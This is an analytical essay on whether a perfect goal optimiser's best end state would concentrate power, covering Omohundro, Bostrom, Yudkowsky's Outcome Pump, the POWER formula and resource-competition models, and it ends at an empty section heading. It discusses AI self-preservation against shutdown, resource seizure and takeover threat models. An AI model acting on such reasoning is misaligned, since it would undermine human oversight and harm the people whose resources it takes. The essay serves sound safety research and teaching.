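# The strong form of instrumental convergence: would a perfect goal optimiser's end states concentrate power?

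## What does the strong form of instrumental convergence claim?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For example, one woman may save money to visit her sister and another to buy a boat, though their final goals are unrelated. Money, health and knowledge help with so many projects that we can guess people want them without knowing what for.

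Since the late 2000s, researchers have applied this idea to AI, where a machine's final goals might be unlike anything humans have ever wanted. The ordinary thesis is about what such a machine would have reason to do, whereas the strong form is about outcomes and does not involve a machine acting. Suppose a perfect search went through every physically possible future and picked the one that best satisfied some goal. The strong form is the claim that, for most goals, a single party would hold most of the power in that future.

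### Drives and convergent goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known early version of the ordinary thesis in *The Basic AI Drives*, which set out to refute the assumption that an AI system with a harmless goal is harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his account, a system that seeks goals will tend to model its own operation and improve itself. A system that improves itself will tend to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how good it is for the agent. The system will then act more and more like the rational agent of economics.

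Two of Omohundro's drives, self-protection and acquiring resources, bear directly on power. He later illustrated self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) with a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quotes Omohundro's argument about resources in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopaedia-style article from about 2016. The argument is that all computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and free energy, and that having more of these helps with almost any goal.

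In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) kept the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive", because he thought it suggested a felt urge of the kind people sometimes resist with willpower. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though filing one is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because it prevents trouble that would interfere with nearly all of a person's other goals. He also paired the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence, and convergence is one of the few ways left to predict its behaviour.

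Bostrom's wording of the thesis has become standard. He writes that "several instrumental values can be identified which are convergent", meaning that an agent that attains them is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in many different circumstances. He takes this claim about what helps agents to imply a claim about what they do, namely that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

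Bostrom discusses five kinds of instrumental value. An agent that still exists next year can work for its goal next year, so it has a reason to survive. It is more likely to work for its present goal in the future if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change. Better thinking, better technology and more resources also make success more likely. He qualifies these claims throughout. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for a good mind of its own, and he mentions the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a rock for life. An agent may also find no resources left to take if its rivals have already secured all the accessible ones.

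Power is not on Bostrom's list. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the concept plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. Later writers introduced it as a heading that covers most of the items, since staying alive, knowing more and owning more all make an agent better able to get what it wants.

Where concentrated power appears in Bostrom's paper, he assumes it. His largest claims about technology and resources concern a "singleton", a superintelligent agent that has no significant rivals and can therefore settle global policy on its own. He argues that, for an extremely wide range of final goals, such an agent would spread through space and gather resources without limit. The strong form has to show that power would become concentrated, starting from a world in which many parties hold some.

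### The claim as a procedure

In the strong form of instrumental convergence, a goal is a ranking of end states, which are conditions of the world. An end state can be the condition of the world at a single final moment, such as the number of paperclips in existence on some date, or a lasting arrangement, such as a civilisation that flourishes for a billion years. It is reachable if some physically possible course of events leads to it from the present. An idealised optimiser is a procedure that always finds the highest-ranked reachable end state for a given goal, without error and without using any resources.

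1. List every end state that is reachable from the present. States that the laws of physics forbid drop out of the list. States that are merely very unlikely stay in.
2. Choose a goal and rank the whole list by it. The goal may concern paperclips, chess or human happiness, and it need not mention power at all.
3. Return the state at the top of the ranking.
4. Inspect that state. Does one party or process hold most of the control over resources and decisions, so that nobody else can overrule it?

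We then repeat the last three steps with other goals. In symbols, let R be the set of reachable end states, let C be the part of R in which power is concentrated, and let top(g) be the state in R that scores highest under goal g. The strong form is the claim that top(g) lies in C for most goals g.

The search is passive because it only ranks possible end states and does not act on the world. It produces no plan for bringing about the top-ranked state, and no agent wants it to happen.

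The claim's terms "concentrated" and "most" still need defining. "Concentrated" requires a way to measure power in a state, which is a separate problem. "Most" requires a way to count goals, a difficulty that writers on the ordinary thesis have already faced. Tarsney asks whether an agent with randomly chosen final goals would be more likely than not to pursue the thing in question. Yudkowsky's Arbital article uses a cruder test, in which a strategy counts as convergent if it is best for at least 90 per cent of the goals that a short and tractable computer program can express. He calls the threshold arbitrary. The two tests weight goals differently, so a claim about most goals could pass one and fail the other.

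The name "strong form" is not settled either, and it seems to have no founding paper. Yudkowsky uses "strong forms" in the Arbital article, but for the orthogonality thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses "strong version" for a claim about how far agents would go in pursuit of power. A similar idea appears in Raemon's online dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* One speaker there argues that the danger comes from the difficulty of the search, not from the AI that decides, though he is discussing plans rather than end states. The clearest early description of a search without an agent predates Omohundro's paper.

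### The outcome pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you connect the pump to a coin, specify heads and toss the coin, you will see heads. The pump only removes the futures in which the coin lands tails. It is not sentient and breaks no law of physics.

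The pump can also handle matters of degree, because its user writes a "future function" that sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. Suppose heads brings a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time. With a fair coin, the share of futures that survive is 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails, so the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, an outcome with ordinary probability P and reset probability r has a weight of P × (1 − r) after the pump has acted. The future function plays the part of the goal, since outcomes with a lower reset probability survive more often.

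In Yudkowsky's example, your mother is inside a burning building, you are in a wheelchair, and you set the future function to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions and try again, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Both times, the pump has produced an outcome that the function favours. Yudkowsky's point was that human values are too complicated for a short wish to capture, and he said in a note of May 2024 that the central example is not about an AI. The story shows how a ranking alone can select an outcome, but it is no evidence for the strong form, because nobody in it ends up with power.

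The pump's Emergency Regret Button is closer to the subject. Every future function carries a huge penalty for outcomes in which the user presses it. After the explosion you reach for the button, and a flaming beam drops out of the sky and kills you. This happens because a future in which you die first avoids the penalty. So a person can lose the ability to overrule a process without any agent having tried to take it away, though a bystander might think the machine was defending itself against its off switch. The episode is still weak support for the strong form, because the penalty is built into the pump and doesn't come from the wish about your mother.

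The pump also falls short of an idealised optimiser. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine spits out money, and the reset probability is 99.999999 per cent for $10 and 99.99999 per cent for $100. One in a hundred million $10 outcomes and one in ten million $100 outcomes therefore escape a reset, so the pump favours the larger sum by a factor of only ten. If the machine were a thousand times likelier to pay out $10 before any resets, you would still almost certainly end up with $10. And when an outcome is too improbable, the time machine suffers a mechanical failure before it occurs. An idealised optimiser has neither limit and returns the best reachable state, however improbable the path to it.

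Both devices leave out four things that any real agent has to deal with: planning, desire, learning and the resources used in searching. The pump does not plan, since it has no representation of the gas main or of what a spark would do to it. Neither device can learn from a future that ends in a reset, because that future never happens. The search uses none of its user's resources, however many futures it discards.

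These omissions weaken several familiar arguments. Bostrom's agent has a reason to survive because its later actions will help achieve its goal, but a passive search takes no later actions. His agent protects its goal from change because it will need that goal again, whereas the search applies its ranking only once. Better thinking can't help a search that already finds the best state. The arguments about technology and resources still hold in some form, because matter, energy and machinery affect how well a state scores. But a high-scoring state full of matter and machinery isn't necessarily one in which a single party controls it all.

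### Diamonds and paperclips

Yudkowsky himself placed the convergence in the steps towards a goal rather than in end states. His Arbital article opens with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a structure of giant metal pipes and superconducting cables. She has no idea what it is for, but she can conclude that somebody built it for a purpose, because efficient transport of energy and materials is useful to anyone who manufactures anything. The aliens might be making diamonds or paperclips. Yudkowsky remarks that these end states may have almost nothing in common, since "a diamond might contain no iron", but the two projects share many of the steps along the way.

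His definition takes the same approach. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. He divides all policies into those that include some strategy X and those that don't. If, for most goals, the best policy includes X, then X is a convergent instrumental strategy. This closely resembles the formula for the strong form, except that he sorts policies rather than end states.

In one respect he comes very close to the strong form, because he denies that an agent needs a separate desire for resources in order to gather them. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket, but only to get somewhere else, so it would be a mistake to infer that they enjoy buying tickets. In the same way, an agent can gather resources because it is optimising for a goal that doesn't mention them. He describes convergence as a logical property of the space of possible agents, not a forecast about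 any particular laboratory. His version therefore doesn't require a desire for power, but it is still a claim about agents and how their conduct converges.

The ordinary argument therefore doesn't establish the strong form, because the means an agent uses to reach its goal may no longer exist at the end. Yudkowsky notes that a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to dismantle a working paperclip factory, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was ever going to make. After that, the factory would be useful only as metal. If the end state is a final moment, everything the agent acquired along the way, including whatever let it control the planet, might by then have been turned into paperclips. The diamond project might likewise end with everything turned into diamond. The ordinary thesis would then hold for both goals, but the end states would not clearly support the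 strong form.

The strong form can also hold when the ordinary thesis fails. The best reachable state for some goal might be one in which a single party rules everything, even though any actual agent that tried to bring it about would almost certainly fail, and would serve its goal better by not trying. Such an agent would have no reason to seize power. The word "strong" can mislead because it suggests that the strong form implies the ordinary thesis, when in fact neither implies the other.

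Yudkowsky warns that showing a strategy is convergent requires comparing it with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. If you want to get to San Francisco, paying him $20,000 for a plane ticket beats staying at home, but it isn't your best option if somebody else sells the ticket for $400. For the strong form, one has to show that no reachable state in which power is spread out scores higher than the best state in which it is concentrated. This comparison is especially demanding because a perfect search includes states that depend on wildly improbable cooperation, such as one in which billions of independent people happen to devote themselves to paperclips without quarrelling.

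### Four claims to keep apart

Discussions of instrumental convergence run together at least four claims about power.

1. Power is useful for many goals.
2. For most goals, the end state that an idealised optimiser would return is one in which power is concentrated. This is the strong form.
3. A rational agent with almost any goal would pursue power.
4. A trained system, meaning an actual AI model whose behaviour comes from training, would pursue power.

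In Omohundro's example, electricity, processors and freedom from interruption all help anyone who wants to play good chess, and power is a way to get them. Thorstad calls the general version of this claim about usefulness Goal Realization. It concerns only what would raise the chances of success, so it can be true of a chess player who never tries to gain power.

For the chess goal, the strong form is about whichever reachable end state contains the most good chess. That state presumably has a lot of chess-playing hardware, which one party may or may not control. A million independent machines that play superbly against one another might produce as much good chess as the same machines under central control. If so, the usefulness of power would not determine whether the strong form holds for this goal. For it to hold, something about central control itself would have to increase the amount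 of good chess.

The claim about rational agents has to account for what the passive search left out, including agents' other goals and the risk of failure. Thorstad calls this claim Goal Pursuit and separates it from the claim that power is useful, noting that Bostrom joins the two with the word "implying". He doubts the inference because agents usually have more than one goal. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Risk can also count against seeking power. A chess machine with a 1% chance of seizing the world's computers and a 99% chance of being destroyed in the attempt may play more chess if it does not try. The idealised optimiser does not face this risk because it selects an end state directly rather than trying to reach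 one.

A trained system may never weigh that gamble. Yudkowsky observes that a program won't automatically treat more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more hardware. He allows for another route, in which programmers add hardware, results improve, and training reinforces whatever behaviour led to the extra hardware. Both routes depend on facts about the system and its training that a ranking of end states does not include. To get from power-seeking to catastrophe, Tarsney adds two premises. One is that developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained the tendency out of it. The other is that a superhuman system which valued power as a means would endanger humanity. He defends only part of the premise about power and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

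## Can power be concentrated in an end state?

The last step of the search procedure is to check whether one party holds most of the control in the top-ranked state. This assumes that a party can have power in an end state, which depends on what both terms mean. Power can mean options, the ability to bring about many different outcomes from a given position, or control, the share of resources and decisions that one party commands. An emperor may own a whole country and yet have almost no options, because custom prescribes how he spends every hour. A party also needs a future in which to use its options, and in an end state the future has either run out or settled into a pattern.

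### A formula for options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned the idea of power as options into a formula called POWER. They developed it to prove that optimal policies tend to seek power, but we can apply it to any single state.

The formula applies to a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns each state a number, which an agent collects for each step it spends there.

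POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state we want to measure, R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. V\*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of s, the largest discounted total reward that any policy can collect from s onwards, including the reward at s. E is the expected value, which here is the average of the bracketed expression over randomly drawn reward functions.

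Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. They multiply the result by (1 − γ)/γ to correct the scale. If every future step brought a reward of 1, the discounted total would be γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ) and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes that total 1. POWER is therefore the best average reward per future step that an agent could get from s, averaged over the goals it might have.

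Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This distribution over goals is symmetric because it favours no state over another. Let s be a terminal state, where every action leads straight back to s. An agent there collects R(s) at every step forever, for a discounted total of R(s)/(1 − γ). To calculate POWER, we subtract the first R(s), which leaves R(s) × γ/(1 − γ), then multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which gives R(s). For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0.3, the total is 3. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 2.7, and multiplying by 1/9 gives 0.3. POWER is the average of this result over all the rewards we might draw, so a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2.

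The calculation does not depend on what the terminal state contains, so an empire under a single ruler and a heap of dust both get 1/2.

One step earlier, the agent can choose any of n terminal states. The same cancellation leaves the largest of n random rewards. On average, n random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal gaps, and the highest point lies one gap below 1. The POWER of this earlier state is therefore n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three terminal states and 0.9 for nine. An agent with nine options has a POWER of 0.9 until it chooses and 0.5 afterwards, whichever it picks. On this measure, an agent has more power while it can still choose between terminal states than after it reaches one, and no terminal state gives it more power than another.

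Other measures of options give the same result. Information-theoretic empowerment, an older measure, is how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes a set number of steps later. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of observable states the agent can reach in that many steps, which is zero for every terminal state. Tarsney defines power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent can choose between, and an agent that has reached its final outcome has nothing left to choose. A lopsided distribution over goals can give one terminal state more POWER than another. Turner and colleagues note that if every goal drawn rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER of all, but that result comes from the assumption about the goals.

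The best route to an end state need not pass through the state with the most options. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a follow-up to an early version of the theorem, gives the example of a student who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. She can also go to college after trade school. If she cares mainly about the long run, trade school has a POWER of 3/4 and college only 2/3. Yet for two thirds of goals, the best career is one of the two that college offers, so she goes straight to college. The post concludes that no general theorem can show that agents seek the future states with the most power, because some of those states are too far out of the way. A search over end states gives options even less weight, because it ranks only the careers.

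### Lasting states that could still change

A terminal state, which an agent can never leave, is an extreme kind of end state. The members of a civilisation that flourishes for a billion years could presumably wreck or reform it at any point. Turner and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing states an agent can stay in from states it cannot leave. In one of their examples, the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, and its POWER is 2/3, the same as for any choice between two terminal states. In another, the agent can visit the second state but has to come straight back, and its POWER falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because visiting a state every other step is worth less than staying in it.

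A lasting end state can therefore contain options. Suppose a ruler maintains one arrangement but could switch to any of eight others, all equally permanent. Her POWER is 0.9. If she then makes the present arrangement irreversible, her POWER drops to 0.5, though nothing visible has changed. For most goals, the search would not distinguish the two cases. If the goal ranks worlds by their number of paintings, two worlds with the same number get the same score, even if a ruler could burn them all in one and nobody could in the other. So the search favours states with many options only if the goal itself rewards having them.

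A party can also have many options and no influence over anyone else. Thorstad imagines a Dreamland, a closed network of states in which an agent can get from any state to any other in one step but can never leave the network. The states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If there are 99 of them and the agent may stay in any one, its POWER is 0.99. The agent therefore scores higher than the ruler, though it governs nobody. The ruler's score rises to match if we describe her world in more detail. For example, if we also record which of eleven colours she chooses for her curtains, her nine arrangements become 99.

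### Why options don't come in shares

POWER also describes only one agent and treats everybody else as part of the environment, but measuring concentration requires comparing parties. Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended the measure to games with several players. Each player has a randomly chosen goal, and a player's power is the best reward she could expect given what the others are actually doing.

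In a game of chess where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the two rewards always add up to 0. If both players are beginners, either could win by playing well against the other's weak moves, so each has a power of nearly 1, for a total of nearly 2. Stavrianos proved that in games with a constant total reward, the players' powers add up to at least that constant. They equal it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. As the beginners improve, each has fewer mistakes to exploit and their combined power shrinks. Stavrianos also suspects, but has not proved, that players who all share one goal can each have as much power as possible at the same time. If so, one player's power has to come at another's expense only when they are opponents who play well.

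Control is easier to divide, because only one party can have the final say over a tonne of iron. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad points out that an agent might want POWER to benefit humanity. High POWER is therefore weak evidence that one party controls the rest, and the strong form needs a measure of control itself.

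### The largest holder's share

A simple measure of concentration is the largest holder's share of control. It is 0.01 if a hundred parties control equal estates, and 1 under an absolute emperor. We can call power concentrated when the largest share is more than half and the other parties, even acting together, cannot overrule its holder. Both conditions are needed. A king may own most of the land and still have to obey parliament. A party's share of resources can also differ from its share of decisions, since somebody with 51 per cent of a company's voting shares wins every ordinary vote.

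We can say that people "cannot" overrule a ruler if they know of no policy that would do it, even if one exists. Otherwise almost no ruler would count as secure. A billion subjects could bring down a tyrant if they all refused his orders on the same morning, but they may have no way of arranging it. Turner and colleagues observe that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They propose a similar standard for bounded agents, a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about.

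The largest share measures only the top party's position, so it stays the same if the second-richest party gives land to the poorest. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses a stricter standard, the Pigou–Dalton condition, under which any transfer of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the total score. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also propose a total that penalises inequality, built from people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. These are objectives for AI systems that are meant to protect human power, so they have to account for inequality anywhere in the population. The largest share is enough for the strong form, which is about whether one party dominates.

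To use the measure, we have to distinguish resources that suit a goal from resources that somebody commands. If a planet consisted entirely of paperclips, all its matter would suit the goal of having paperclips, but there might be nobody in charge of it. One test of command is whether the resources would be used differently if a party made a different decision or an automated process had different instructions. If a factory manager decides to make staples and the machines switch over, she commands the machines. The planet of paperclips would stay as it is whatever anyone decided, so there is no control left to divide and the largest share is undefined.

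The strong form would be true by definition if we said that the goal itself holds all the power on such a planet, because an idealised optimiser always returns the state that suits the goal best. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow making a similar complaint about the ordinary thesis. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, then of course power is useful, and the claim is uninteresting.

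The test also clarifies the case of the ruler who made her arrangement irreversible. If automated machinery now enforces the arrangement and does not respond to her orders, control has passed from her to the machinery. Power is still concentrated because a single process directs everything, even though nobody in that world has any options left.

### The last moment and the long run

Suppose a goal ranks end states by the number of paperclips at midnight on a certain date. In the best reachable state, as much matter as possible is paperclips by midnight, including the machines that made the rest. A surviving owner would slightly lower the count, since the few grams of iron in her body could have been made into paperclips. Even if she survived, she would have no time left to give an order, so the test of command could not be applied. One party may have ruled the planet until 11.59, but that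 is part of the path to the end state. Nobody need hold power at midnight, so the strong form fails for this goal.

Now suppose the goal counts the paperclips in existence in every year of the next billion. Clips rust, meteorites hit them, and other people may want the metal. The score therefore depends on what happens after the clips are made, and some matter has to remain as tools and guards to replace losses and keep others away. Whoever directs that equipment could use it for something else, and so has control in the end state itself. Turner and colleagues' analysis of very patient agents is similar. In the limit where the discount factor γ reaches 1, only the long-run proportion of time the agent spends in each state counts, so temporary rewards stop mattering. The billion-year total would likewise depend on the upkeep and hardly at all on the years spent acquiring the planet.

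However, an arrangement doesn't always need someone to maintain it. A diamond drifting in empty space could last a very long time with nobody in charge of it. When an arrangement does need maintenance, many agents can share the work, just as thousands of local authorities can keep a country's roads in repair without any one of them controlling the network.

Humans could also lose control without any single party gaining most of it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* discusses a paper in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that gradual improvements in AI could cost humans their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking", because machines would become more competitive at work and decision-making. If a thousand independent AI-run firms ended up with equal shares of everything, humans would control almost nothing, yet the largest share would be only 0.001.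 Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes AI gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. Human disempowerment alone is not enough for the strong form, which requires one party to end up with most of the control.

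## Why might the best end state for a goal be one with concentrated power?

A goal that never mentions power could still have a top-ranked state in which one party controls nearly everything, if central control raises the score. Writers on AI risk have suggested several ways this could happen. Other people's projects use matter that the goal could use. An optimiser may push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. Extreme states may be hard to reach without a process that controls a great deal, and hard to maintain unless somebody defends them. Most of these writers had agents in mind, so each argument needs rechecking for a search that only ranks end states.

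### Competing uses

Iron used in a bridge can't also be used for paperclips, so an AI system built to make paperclips would compete with people for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled this kind of competition mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, partly to answer people who expect that a powerful AI system would leave humans alone if it had no interest in them.

The model divides the universe into regions. Each region has a finite number of possible states, and what an agent does there determines which state comes next. The agent also has a pool of resources, which it allocates among the regions at every step. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has put there, and actions can use up resources or produce more of them. Technology counts as a resource, since owning a machine can make new actions possible. The agent might have to use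 up resources to reach a distant region.

The agent scores only the final state of each region and adds up the scores, which brings the model unusually close to the strong form. The agent also finds the best feasible strategy without error or effort, though unlike a passive search, it has to act to reach the result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think we can predict such outcomes better than the plans that lead to them. If you play chess against a vastly stronger program, you can predict that it will win even though you can't predict its next move.

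Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that every state of that region gets the same score. A series of actions there is, roughly, a "cheap lunch" if it returns at least the resources it uses and also yields something new, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it takes to make them. If an optimal strategy leaves enough resources idle to start a cheap lunch, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This result is weak because the agent might do equally well by leaving the region alone.

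A further theorem gives conditions under which an optimal agent must take resources from a region, first for a region it doesn't care about. Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources. If a cheap lunch in the region supplies what the agent needs to score more than u, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. The result extends to a region the agent does care about. Let Δ be the gap between the scores of that region's best and worst states. If the extra resources make a score above u + Δ possible elsewhere, every optimal strategy still takes something. For example, suppose u is 100 and timber from a forest would raise it to 110. If the forest's best and worst states differ by at most 5 points, the agent will fell trees. If they differ by 15, the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

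"Something" could be as little as a single tree. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show a region being stripped almost bare. Each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may value 1s more in some regions than in others, and not at all in some.

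Suppose a region that doesn't count toward the goal reads 101 and a region that does reads 000. The agent burns all three cells in the worthless region and uses the energy to fill the other with 1s, so the universe ends as XXX and 111. In general, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the worthless region has cells, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells or all but one. If two were left, the agent could do better. If a 0 remained elsewhere, it could burn one of the two to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0s remained, it must have burned a useful cell, and it could have burned the two worthless cells instead, one for the energy and one to set the useful cell to 1.

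Caring about a region doesn't protect it either. If the region's 1s have any value to the agent, it leaves at most one 0 there and either burns the other cells or sets them to 1, so inhabitants who want their region to stay 0110 never get their wish. The agent may even burn 1s that it values. If a 1 is worth two points in one region and three in another, the agent will burn a two-point 1 to make a three-point 1 when it has no better source of energy.

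Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this to the Earth, where each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds around a hundred million joules in living matter. They argue that richer supplies in space don't show that the agent would leave the Earth alone, because it could take both. To show that, one has to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. Similarly, their agent trades with humans for as long as trading brings in more than taking would.

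The model's main weakness as support for the strong form is that it contains only one agent, so everything the agent seizes goes into a single pool. If a separate agent ran each region and all of them wanted the same weighted total of 1s, they could burn the same cells, pass the energy to one another and finish in exactly the same state. Also, no one needs to be in charge when the Bit Universe stops, since the useful energy may all be spent by then.

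An independent party who keeps useful resources for some other purpose still lowers a state's score in the search, so the top-ranked state will tend not to contain such a party, at least when more resources would always further the goal. That state may still contain a million owners who all serve the goal, or no owner at all.

### What the goal leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a more general argument in a comment on Jaron Lanier's Edge essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

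A later post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, objects that this is "not immediately obvious". It accepts that maximising something will probably push other variables to unusual values, but treats this as less certain for a system that only has to make 15 widgets.

Most goals leave out who holds power, so Russell's argument might suggest that an optimiser would push the distribution of power to an extreme. That extreme could be a single ruler or complete equality, and we need to know which an optimiser would choose. A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) helps because it makes the assumptions explicit.

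In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot receives a "proxy" objective, which rewards only some of them. All the attributes draw on one limited budget, and each has a lowest possible value. The theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest value there. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which the robot could spend on an attribute the proxy rewards, raising the proxy score. So the robot hadn't yet reached the state with the highest score.

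Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5, which reaches that limit, and none can fall below 0. If the proxy rewards only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The proxy score rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total of all four quantities falls from 20 to about 14.1.

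Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that driving an attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal", since the minimum may be tolerable. But they also prove that the human's loss can exceed any limit if an attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

We can apply the theorem to power by treating the spread of power as an attribute, measured as 1 minus the largest holder's share. If keeping power spread out uses up some of the budget, an optimiser whose goal doesn't depend on power will drive the spread to its minimum and leave one party holding everything. For example, rival governments maintain separate armies and courts and employ negotiators, which takes people and resources that could have gone towards the goal.

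But concentrated power takes resources to maintain too. A tyrant needs guards and informers, and a single office that runs everything may run much of it badly. Suppose we make the largest share of power the attribute, and maintaining it takes more resources as it grows. The same theorem then implies that the largest share will be as small as possible in the best end state, so power will be spread as evenly as it can be. We can't use the theorem to determine which version describes the real world, because the resources each arrangement needs are among its assumptions. If neither arrangement needs any, the two kinds of state tie at the top of the ranking, and the goal provides no reason to return one over the other.

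A goal that doesn't mention power therefore implies only indifference about who holds it, so any push towards concentration has to come from the relative costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy supports this reading. They show that a suitably chosen proxy can leave out some attributes and still lead the robot to real improvements, provided the robot has to keep every missing attribute at its starting value. The harm in their model depends on the robot being able to trade one attribute for another. They warn that the remedy would be hard to implement because nobody has a full list of the attributes to protect.

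Things are very different when a goal gives some credit for power, even by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that tries to maximise its average reward over time. The agent gets a large reward, M, for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If a faulty version of the reward also gives M/20 for each step spent at an instrumental goal, the agent stays there permanently and never collects M.

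Suppose M is 100 and the agent can collect it only once every thousand steps. That averages 0.1 per step, compared with 5 for staying put. If the instrumental goal is a position of power, then somebody holds that position in the lasting arrangement. But this result depends on the small reward for power, so it doesn't support the strong form for goals without that reward.

### Routes to extreme states

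Turning a planet into diamond would take mining, energy and transport across its whole surface. Any process that managed this would presumably control much of the planet first. If extreme states can only be reached through work on this scale, reaching one might involve gaining control, whether or not control is part of the goal.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect something like this. In a real-time strategy game, players with enough time can build, destroy and move units and buildings, so the position of one tank now has little effect on the game much later. The amount of each resource does affect the later game, because building or destroying anything uses up resources. More generally, he argues, an agent can control many variables close to it, but only a handful of them affect anything far away. Agents that want to control distant things will therefore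 compete for the same handful.

If the distant future depends on a few quantities, then whoever sets those quantities determines the future. Wentworth thinks instrumental convergence depends on whether a world has this feature, and he points out that we can describe the feature without mentioning agents. It therefore suits the strong form better than most arguments for the ordinary thesis do. Turner accepted most of this but added that some goals don't depend even on those few quantities. For example, an agent that scores every outcome equally has no use for any of them.

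Even if a goal requires control over a bottleneck, many people can share that control. Ten firms could share the world's iron and agree to make only paperclips. Some large changes have also happened without anyone directing them. Billions of people have changed the composition of the atmosphere by burning fuel, and for most of that time nobody meant to.

The Outcome Pump, which resets time until a favoured outcome occurs, is a harder test because it can use routes that depend on luck. Suppose a planet could become diamond either because a machine gains control of it and converts it, or because the atoms happen to fall into place without any direction. Suppose also, for illustration, that before any resets the controlled route has a chance of one in 10⁶ and the lucky route one in 10³⁰. Both end in diamond, so the pump resets both with the same probability and their relative odds don't change.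 The controlled route is still 10²⁴ times more common among the futures that remain. The pump would therefore almost always produce a history that contained a controller, even though it doesn't need one.

An idealised optimiser ignores those odds. If the machine would leave some of its own metal behind, the lucky route ends in a slightly purer diamond, so the search returns that state instead. The argument from reachability therefore works only for a search that accounts for how likely each route is. Even then, it implies control on the way to the end state, and power is concentrated in the end state itself only if the controller still exists and still has something to decide.

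### Surviving interference

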